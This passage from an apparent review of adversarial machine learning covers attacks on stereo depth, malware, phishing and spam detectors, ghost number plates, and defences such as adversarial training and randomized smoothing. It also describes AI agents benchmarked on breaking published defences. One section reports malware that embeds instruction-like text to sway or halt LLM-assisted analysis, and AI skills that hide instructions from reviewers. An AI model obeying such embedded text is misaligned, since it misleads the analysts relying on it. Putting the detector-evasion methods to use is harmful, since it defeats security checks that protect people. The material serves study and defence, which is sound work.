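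Test speed also matters. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, the car park's limit, so the cars had about 22 seconds to detect the sign. At 30 mph they would have had less than 4 seconds, so a hiding attack would have had fewer chances to fail.

A single commercial system can still be vulnerable. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. The newer tests suggest that such a result is weak evidence about other cars, or even about how the same car reads other signs.

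### Attacking distance instead of labels

Some cars and robots judge distance with a *stereo camera*, a pair of cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift is the *disparity*, and nearer objects have a larger one:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{focal length} \times \text{distance between cameras}}{\text{disparity}}$$

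Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart, with a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels. The back of a van 10 metres away then has a disparity of 30 pixels. If the van has identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a stripe in the left picture matches the correct stripe in the right picture and its neighbours equally well. Matching a stripe to one of these neighbours gives a disparity of 20 or 40 pixels, which puts the van at 15 or 7.5 metres.

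*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test in which a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The attack changes the distance estimate but not the class, so a system could make this mistake even if it labeled the vehicle correctly. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Rampazzi also pointed out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker.

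The team reported that a small pattern in the right place can be enough. Repetition alone may not be enough. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern hardly changed the distance estimate, which was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) lists repeated blocks, many gaps and a lack of blur as the three most important features of an effective patch.

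### Files that still have to run

Changing one byte of a program may make it crash, whereas an image with a few changed pixels is still an image. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, consider this perhaps the main difference between attacking image classifiers and attacking malware detectors. Many detectors examine the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as a request to write to a file. Replacing that request with one to read a file might make the program look harmless, but ransomware that can't write to files can't encrypt them. A detector might therefore give a very low score to a list of features that no working ransomware has.

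Requests, like words, are discrete, so a gradient can only indicate which features matter. The attacker then has to find a change that moves those features in the right direction without breaking the program. Some features are much easier to change than others. For instance, adding text to the end of a file takes far less work than changing the program's requests.

PDF files were an early test case. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online detector, and found that even simple attacks substantially lowered its scores and accuracy. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016), Xu, Qi and Evans altered real files instead of feature lists and ran the results in an isolated environment to check that the files were still malicious. For all 500 malicious PDFs in the study, their search found working versions that evaded PDFrate,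 and it did the same for a second detector.

Sharif used optimisation to guide tools that rewrite a program's instructions without changing what it does. The rewritten programs misled neural networks trained to detect malware. The changes are spread through the code that runs, so a defender can't delete them as padding.

Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack on Android malware detectors to meet all four of their constraints. An earlier attack added entries to the list of permissions an app requests. This left the app's behaviour unchanged, but a defender can strip out permissions the app never uses. The new attack instead transplants working code from other apps. In experiments on a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, it evaded both DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a version of DREBIN hardened against evasion. It produced thousands of altered apps, taking a few minutes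 each on average.

The researchers also argue that a limit on the number of changed features is unrealistic for malware. A large change to a photograph is visible, but people who install an app don't see its feature list, so an attacker can change many features as long as the app works and looks normal. A detector that resists small changes to its features may therefore offer little protection against a real attacker.

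By 2019, few studies had tested whether attacks survive in a working file. Pierazzi and colleagues counted roughly 40 papers on malware among more than 1,600 on adversarial machine learning from the previous six years. Many of the malware papers altered only the features, so their success rates don't show how many working files would have evaded detection.

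## What attackers do against deployed systems

An altered file that fools a malware classifier may still fail against the product that contains the classifier. A deployed service usually combines the classifier with other checks, which may cover who sent the input, how often, and from which account. An attacker has to get past all of them and rarely finds out which one blocked the input.

### Four layers at Facebook

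Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, describe how Facebook stops spam. (One of them worked for its parent company, Meta.) Suppose someone wants to post a pornographic image with text that lures people to a link. The post has to get through four layers:

1. *Automation.* The first layer looks for scripts and bots. It blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time.
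2. *Access.* Nobody can post without an account, so the second layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. *Activity.* The third layer examines what the account does, including how fast it acts and whom it contacts.
4. *Application.* The last layer classifies the content itself, for example as nudity or hate speech. Research papers usually attack the deep networks in this layer.

Suppose a spammer's posts have a 50% chance of getting through each of four layers of defense, independently of the others. About 6% of the posts appear. If the spammer uses an adversarial image that always fools the content classifier, 12.5% appear, and the other three layers still block seven posts in eight.

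A separate step then chooses the response. Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, make the user solve a puzzle to prove they are human, or wait. The layers also share information, so a slightly suspicious account may get a lower posting limit without any visible block. The same post can get different responses at different times.

This undermines query attacks, which rely on every answer coming from the classifier. In a binary search of ten queries, about five images should get past the classifier. If another layer independently blocks 10% of such posts, the attacker has a 41% chance of at least one misleading answer. Repeating queries would expose the false answers, but repetition also triggers the automation layer.

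The activity layer works because spammers have to post far more than ordinary users do. Each spam post earns very little, since hardly anyone buys fake sunglasses from a stranger. The layer will miss patient spammers who imitate ordinary behaviour, but Apruzzese and colleagues accept this because few spammers would find the effort worthwhile.

Attackers can evade a detector even when it has several layers of defense. In a 2020 contest, the winning malware detector combined known signatures, machine learning and a check for repeated queries, and it stopped 77% of the files that attackers submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their files past every detector by embedding each malicious program in another program.

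### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, to learn how common adversarial examples are outside the laboratory. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. But many victims would never know that such an attack had happened, so the researchers also went through the logs of a commercial phishing detector.

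A phishing page imitates a real company's page, often to steal passwords. The detector applies several image classifiers to a screenshot of the page to identify logos, compare the page with others and look for forms. It then produces a confidence score and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

The study covered the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. That month the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers searched these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after reviewing about 4,600 pages. The detector had marked the pages they discarded as uncertain because they differed from its training data, for instance by showing a company's new logo.

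| What the attacker had done | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Added background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

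The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking interfere with software that extracts text from images, and phishers have used such methods for decades. Anyone with an image editor could make these changes without knowing how the detector works.

The sample can't show how rare gradient attacks are, because it excludes pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless, and the most successful attacks would be among those. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, which favours visible changes over subtle ones. Even for these pages, they could not rule out that an attacker had used a gradient to choose a particular blur. They considered it unlikely, because guessing takes less effort and evidently works to some degree, although the pages in this sample had only made the detector unsure and had ended up in front of an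 analyst.

### A contest that rewarded few queries

A 2021 contest shows how much work evasion can take. Contestants were given ten phishing pages and had to change each page's code, without changing how the page looked, until all seven detectors gave it a phishing probability below 10%. The number of queries decided ties. Four teams achieved the perfect score of 70 within the contest's 42 days.

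| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winning attack used 97% fewer queries than the one in fourth place. The teams also differed greatly in human effort. One person produced the third-place attack in 12 days. The winners were two people from the security company Kaspersky, who watched the public leaderboard and finished on the last day. They had planned to train a surrogate model on the detectors' answers, but when they saw how few queries the leader had needed, they relied on their detailed knowledge of web pages instead. The fourth-place team apparently automated its attack, which took many queries but probably little labour.

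Apruzzese and colleagues estimate that the winners spent eight times as long as the person in third place. The estimate is rough because nobody recorded the hours worked, and the winners' 42 days for two people is only seven times the third-place entrant's 12 days in person-days.

At Clarifai's 2018 price, the fourth team's queries would have cost only $24 and the winners' less than a dollar. Nobody would do weeks of expert work to save $23 unless the rules rewarded using fewer queries. The number of queries matters more when they put an account at risk, but even then it doesn't measure the labour involved.

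### Text that only a machine is meant to notice

Spammers have long relied on knowledge of the product they attack. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last copy of a repeated attachment. The spammer added an earlier, invisible part that listed many reputable web domains. This is a version of the old trick of adding good words to a message, but here the recipient never sees them.

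Bursztein also describes underground services that tested malicious files against antivirus products, and others that disguised files until they passed, sometimes with a warranty. These services in effect sold black-box attacks, since a customer could keep altering and testing a file without computing a gradient or alerting the victim.

Google responded by giving attackers as little feedback as possible and by combining several kinds of filter in Gmail. Services also limited how much each account or internet address could do, which created a black market in accounts and addresses. A rate limit therefore works partly as a price. (Some spammers attacked the training data instead, by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate.)

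Attackers have since begun using hidden text against the language models that help analysts examine malware. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports on 84 samples from four malware families, which Cisco's research group Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Analysis tools often extract the text from a suspicious file and ask a language model what the file does. The malware authors had added text that resembles an instruction to the model. The text has no effect when the program runs, but a model that doesn't separate the analyst's question from the file's contents may follow it.

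In tests, the best of these techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. They can also backfire, because the model has to be able to read the text, so defenders can search for it. But they take almost no effort to use. The text from the earliest example appeared word for word in nine other scripts, by at least four actors.

Other reports from 2026 describe variations. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) covers a comment meant to make a model refuse to continue its analysis, and Fadilpašić's *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (2026) covers text meant to make the analysis produce errors. Human reviewers can miss instructions hidden in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) is part of a series based on an analysis of 35,878 skills.

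### Number plates and faces

In the largest recent case of evasion, ordinary drivers use *ghost plates* against the more than 14,000 cameras that read number plates automatically in the United Kingdom. A ghost plate shows the correct registration and looks normal to a passing police officer, but the cameras can hardly read it because it spoils the picture before any classifier receives it. *New Traffic Cameras Can Detect 'Ghost Plates' Designed To Escape The Law* (Richman, 2026) attributes this effect to reflective plastic, while Police Professional's *New police team to crack down on ‘ghost’ number plates* (2026) describes a transparent film. According to the College of Policing's *Identifying ghost license plates*, the plates do not read correctly on infrared cameras.

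In Birmingham, new cameras detected 4,335 uses of ghost plates by 2,961 vehicles in two weeks (Road Safety GB, *Operation Phantom exposes thousands of illegal ‘ghost plates’ in Birmingham*, 2025). Richman mentions trials that found between a few hundred and a few thousand a day in some busy areas. Both figures come from new detection equipment, so false alarms could inflate them, but the practice is clearly common.

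Using a ghost plate is also cheap. Richman cites a BBC investigation in which some registered plate suppliers openly sold ghost plates without asking for identification. Highways News' *NOW Wireless completes ‘ghost plate’ detection trial with Surrey Police* reports that police linked the large number of ghost plates in Surrey to passenger drop-off charges. Traffic Technology Today's *UK MP calls for crackdown on ghost plates as MAV launches solution* gives the fine as £100 and reports a proposal to raise it to as much as £1,000, with six penalty points. If the police catch a driver on one trip in 100, a £100 fine costs £1 per trip on average, so the driver saves money whenever the plate avoids a charge of more than £1. A £1,000 fine would raise that threshold to £10.

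In 2025 Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer, demonstrated an attack much closer to the laboratory kind, using a sticker with small dots. The sticker leaves a plate fully legible, even in the camera's own picture, but the software often fails to recognise the object as a plate and doesn't record it. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) warns that using the sticker could be a crime in Florida, where the law covers any device that interferes with recording a plate. Jordan's sticker was a demonstration, whereas large numbers of drivers already use ghost plates, which they can buy without any knowledge of machine learning.

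Criminals have attacked face recognition too. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Security researchers carried out three of them. The fourth was a fraud in China in 2018, in which two people animated photographs of strangers with a deepfake app and fed the results into a face check through a modified phone. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices. Apparently they could try as often as they liked without a penalty, so they didn't need an efficient attack.

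### What an attack has to earn

In a public Twitter exchange in 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not computing an adversarial example. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale.

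A simple calculation shows why scale matters. Let n be the number of messages sent, v the average income from one that gets through, and C the cost of optimising the attack. If optimisation raises the chance of getting through from p₀ to p₁, the extra profit is

$$n\,v\,(p_1 - p_0) - C$$

Suppose v is 2 cents, the chance rises from 10% to 30%, and the work costs $500. The spammer then has to send 125,000 messages to break even. If the messages share a recognisable pattern, the operator will probably find it before then. A spy who wants to get one file into one company, however, may gain a great deal from a single success. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides of the Twitter exchange disagreed partly because Sophos was thinking of attackers like the spammer, while many researchers were thinking of attackers like the spy.

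The company that builds a detector may also lose little when the detector fails. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays a ransom after malware gets past a product. The money goes from the customer to the attacker, and the company's contract usually excludes liability. The company still has a reputation to protect, but that is a weaker incentive than having to pay the ransom would be.

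Surveys suggest companies gave these attacks low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues cite 2020 interviews at 28 companies, in which most participants did not know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning and worried mainly about poisoning. When another team asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, the general reaction was "Why do so?" Those answers predate the text-based attacks on AI analysis that Talos has tracked since 2025, so they are weak evidence of what companies think now.

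### The argument over realistic threat models

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran their tests on images, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. 20% experimented on real systems, and 27% did not mention costs. Some of the papers attacked the parts of a system around the model. One altered a picture so that it turned into a different picture when software shrank it, and the classifier then correctly labelled the wrong image.

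They conclude that every threat model should include the costs to attacker and defender. A company should not build a defence against an attack that nobody is likely to attempt, even if the attack would do great damage.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned the usual perturbation budget in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They sorted attackers by how much freedom each had and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

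| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | None found |
| A given input with its content preserved | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks unsuspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

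People who watch a pirated match will tolerate cropping or a thick border, so the pirate has no reason to make the changes invisible. Some attackers would benefit from subtlety, but Gilmer and colleagues found no real product where an attacker needed it. They also pointed out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works in any light and from any angle. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. An intruder could wear printed glasses to fool a face recogniser, but would do better with a mask that also fools the guard.

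Evtimov and Eykholt, who had both worked on putting stickers on stop signs, later made similar criticisms. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) evaluated a widely deployed product and concluded in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that the kind of adversarial example researchers usually study is not a significant concern in practice. Eykholt and Ahmed's team objected that reviewers expect a defence to withstand every future attack but accept attacks that rely on generous assumptions. Their example is a 2023 paper in which a doctor or nurse hides improper access to patient records from a detector. The attack assumes that this person has the detector's internals and, in its weaker version, knows roughly 30% of a week's record accesses, or about 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 in a week.

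The opposing rule is to assume the worst case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner hold that it makes no sense to put an artificial limit on an attacker's computing power. A reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper argued that it is reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on those attackers not knowing what the defence is. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that the point was legitimate.

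Eykholt and Ahmed's team ran a score-based query attack 100 times against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network protected by the Blacklight detector, which was set to store the last 50 queries. Blacklight caught 87 of the attacks. When the attacker sent 35 harmless images between rounds, the number of successful attacks rose from 13 to 23, and with longer runs of harmless images almost all succeeded. Simple monitoring therefore stops a careless attacker and slows a patient one, who has to send extra queries and guess how many the detector stores.

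Records of past attacks have a similar weakness as evidence, because they show which methods are easiest against current defences, and attackers switch methods when defences change. Spammers moved their text into images when filters began analysing the text, and bought accounts when services limited each account. If blurring a logo stopped working, some phishers would try something harder. But a worst-case test is informative only if it includes the changes attackers can make. A phishing detector that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail when someone crops the logo.

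A sensible test would therefore assume that the attacker knows the defence, but allow only the changes that the attacker's actual task permits. Knowledge of a defence can leak suddenly, as in a MITRE ATLAS case where a badly configured server exposed the source code and credentials of the face recognition company Clearview AI. A phisher's need for a page that people trust won't change so suddenly. Costs are a better guide to which weakness a company should fix first, and Berlin's priorities make sense on that basis.

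### Whether AI agents change the costs

The cost argument depends on expert labour being scarce. In the 2021 contest, the attacks that used the fewest queries required people who knew web pages very well, and Berlin named engineering as the main expense. If AI agents can do that work cheaply, attackers could afford methods that are now too expensive, and the worst case would more accurately describe what ordinary criminals do.

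There is little direct evidence that this has happened to evasion attacks. Fetterman writes that attackers are adding AI to their tools, but the evasion technique in the Talos samples is text in a file, which takes almost no effort to write with or without an agent. Ghost plates don't require AI either. Cheaper labour would also help defenders, who could examine more of the uncertain pages that now wait for an analyst. Repeating the phishing contest with agents, and recording the money and human hours each team spends, would measure the change directly.

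## Defending a fixed classifier and testing the defence

An operator can put other checks around a classifier, but some attacks will still reach it. *Adversarial training* is meant to make the classifier itself harder to fool by attacking it throughout training and teaching it the right answer for each altered image.

### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

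$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem: for given weights θ, find the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between them:

1. Take a batch of training images.
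2. Run projected gradient descent on each image against the network in its current state.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.
4. Go on to the next batch.

Step 2 has to generate new adversarial examples each time, because a network trained on a stored set could learn to resist those and still fail on others.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. If the labels y are +1 and −1, the attacker can reduce the score in favour of the correct class to

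$$y\,g(x) - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, with 10,000 weights of 1, the faint brightness pattern adds about 100 to the correct score, but an attacker with ε = 0.02 can take away 200. Adversarial training would therefore push these weights to zero. The classifier would lose a pattern that identifies almost every unattacked picture, which is one reason why adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy.

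Adversarial training also takes much more computation. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch, and a ten-step attack adds ten more, so the computation rises roughly elevenfold. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports training a large network this way for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). If an epoch means 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the network trained on 500 million attacked images. At the reported speed, that took about 43 hours on a cluster of Google's AI chips, even though the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

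Wu and colleagues used a variant called TRADES, which separates accuracy from robustness in the loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D\big(p_\theta(x),\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here p_θ stands for the network's class probabilities and D measures how much they change under attack. A larger β puts more emphasis on stable answers and usually lowers ordinary accuracy. In one test, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 71%.

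Adding training data helped far more. CIFAR-10 has too few images for adversarial training to work well, so researchers add synthetic ones from an image generator. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller network on the original images alone, its accuracy was 77.16% on unaltered images and 56.85% under a forty-step attack. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%.

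### How robust the best models are

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, under AutoAttack. The first three rows come from RobustBench.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top leaderboard entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

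On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous record there, about 59.6%, by 11.4 percentage points, using a very large network trained on web-scale image data. The new record should therefore be about 71%.

The table's undefended network is an old design trained without extra data, so it is a poor baseline for judging how much ordinary accuracy a defence loses. The network of Wu and colleagues has higher ordinary accuracy than this baseline, but the best undefended networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* compares more fairly by matching each defended model on RobustBench with an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

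| Dataset and budget | Defended models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity norm of 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity norm of 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity norm of 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

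About half of these comparisons use a similar design because no figure existed for the same one, but all the ImageNet comparisons use the same design. The ten most robust ImageNet models do better than the average, with a mean ordinary accuracy of 77.94%, though the best undefended model reaches 91%.

Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If every attack on an undefended network succeeds, the ImageNet averages show that the defence adds 8.5 errors per 100 ordinary images and prevents 46.7 per 100 attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence therefore reduces total harm only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

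### A guarantee from noisy copies

Adversarial training provides no provable guarantee, so a stronger attack could lower the figures above. In *randomized smoothing*, which does provide one, the operator makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every brightness value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class.

Suppose the winning class gets a share of at least p_A of all possible noisy copies, and no other class gets more than p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the image with an L2 norm below R can alter the winner, where

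$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. If the operator knows only p_A, the worst case is that all other votes go to a single class, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

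If a classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture "cat" at σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, alters each value by about one and a half brightness steps.

The proof works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and altering the picture moves the whole cloud. The attacker gains most if the network's "cat" region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the cloud's path. Since 90% of the cloud is on the "cat" side, this boundary is 0.32 from the cloud's centre. Moving the cloud by 0.2 leaves 68% of the copies on the "cat" side, and only a move of 0.32 brings the vote down to half. If the region has any other shape, the same move can't take more votes away from "cat". The argument makes no assumption about the network, so it also holds against attacks not yet invented.

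In practice, the operator has to estimate p_A from a sample. Even if all 100,000 copies are labelled "cat", the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by about a third of a brightness step.

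The certificate's guarantee is narrow. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, more than five times the radius in the example. Like any small limit on pixel changes, the certificate doesn't cover cropping a logo or turning a sign by a few degrees. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong vote can have a large certified radius. It covers the vote, not the network's answer to a single copy, so the operator has to classify many copies of each input.

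### When the gradient misleads the attacker

Most defences have no certificate, so researchers judge them by how well they withstand attacks. These tests can be badly misleading if a defence interferes with the attack's gradient but leaves the network as vulnerable as before.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the network. Values of 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6. A tiny change to the input has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never changes the input. The defence therefore appears perfect, even though an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise 0.62 to 0.651, which rounds to 0.7. The value passed to the network then changes by 0.1, about three times the attacker's budget.

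To find such changes, the attacker can keep the rounding when computing the network's output but treat it as returning its input unchanged when computing the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced this technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and called it *backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA. Other defences transform each input at random, so the gradient's direction changes every time. Attackers can average the gradient over many random draws, as they do for printed objects. The three researchers examined nine defences without certificates from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

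### The Sabre case

Reviewers were still missing the same problem six years later. Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters noise out of an image and passes the result to an adversarially trained network. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted it in 2024. The paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against earlier defences.

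In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) pointed out that some of the reported results were impossible. One was an accuracy of about 93% with ε = 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. In a test on spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under twenty steps of projected gradient descent. An attacker can always leave the input alone, so true robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy.

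One line in the code used to test Sabre weakened the attack by applying BPDA to Sabre's filter. The filter already had a useful gradient, and BPDA replaced it with a much worse one. After Carlini removed BPDA and ran more attack steps, accuracy under attack fell to 0% on both MNIST (ε = 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255).

Diallo and Patras then released three revised versions, and Carlini defeated each by changing one line or one setting:

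| Version | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | A faulty rounding function whose gradient pointed the wrong way | Applied BPDA to the rounding | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Third | Rounding with a gradient of zero | Left out the rounding while computing the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | Unclear, but attacking raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy |

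For the second version of Sabre, Carlini trained the CIFAR-10 network himself with the published code, because no trained one was available. On MNIST, attacks on that version succeeded only 21% of the time. But it rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, and earlier work had found that this rounding alone reduced attack success to 13%, so the rest of Sabre seemed to weaken the defence.

Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, which could explain why accuracy rose under attack. They accepted the theoretical limit at ε = 0.5 but argued that no particular attack is guaranteed to find the necessary changes. That is true, but it only shows that their attacks were too weak to measure the defence. They had also used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several standard attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for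 future work. Carlini objected that the term has a settled meaning, an attack designed around the details of a particular defence.

### Standard tests and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack was designed to catch many of these errors without expert tuning. It counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's scores, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

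Under this test, four defences from 2019 and 2020 on RobustBench keep less than 2% accuracy. The result still depends on correct code. Cinà and colleagues found attacks in public software libraries that crashed under certain conditions, and many libraries return an attack's last attempt instead of its best. If an attack fools the network at step 12 but no longer fools it at step 20, the final step, such a library records a failure.

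AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defence, so it can overstate the robustness of even the top leaderboard entries. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. Adding it to the top leaderboard network raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that used BPDA to get past the add-on reduced it to 73.10%, lower than without the add-on. On another network, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%. *VanillaBench* uses only the AutoAttack figures, so it still lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust.

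RobustBench treats the two kinds of test as complementary. It accepts adaptive evaluations from outside researchers and ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. But adaptive attacks take experts a lot of time, and no standard procedure can produce them because each has to fit a particular defence.

### AI agents that attack published defences

If AI agents could design adaptive attacks, every new defence could be tested against one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how close agents are to doing this. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must alter the images to fool the defence. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack.

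To find defences, the team searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 with published code. They couldn't get most of the code to run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose code is short and easy to read.

| Attacker | Research code defeated | Course exercises defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
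| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues had agents work through four stages: run the defence, obtain a gradient, try a single step, then take repeated steps. Of the 51 research defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. No model defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. Some of those defences may therefore be weak even though they survived. The agent also never found the remedy when misleading gradients made repeated steps fail.

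A perfect score may be impossible, because some of the defences may work. Mądry and colleagues' network keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, just over half of its ordinary 87.14%, so by the benchmark's rule AutoAttack doesn't defeat it. A model could also have seen published attacks on some of the defences during its training, although giving agents the attack papers didn't improve their results much.

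These scores come from models released by mid-2025. Agents have become much better at long software tasks since then, so current ones would probably score higher. The attacks were cheap, costing between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the earlier version. This supports the view that AI will reduce the cost of expert attacks, but the agents had the full code of each defence, which a spammer or phisher rarely has.

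### Has there been progress?

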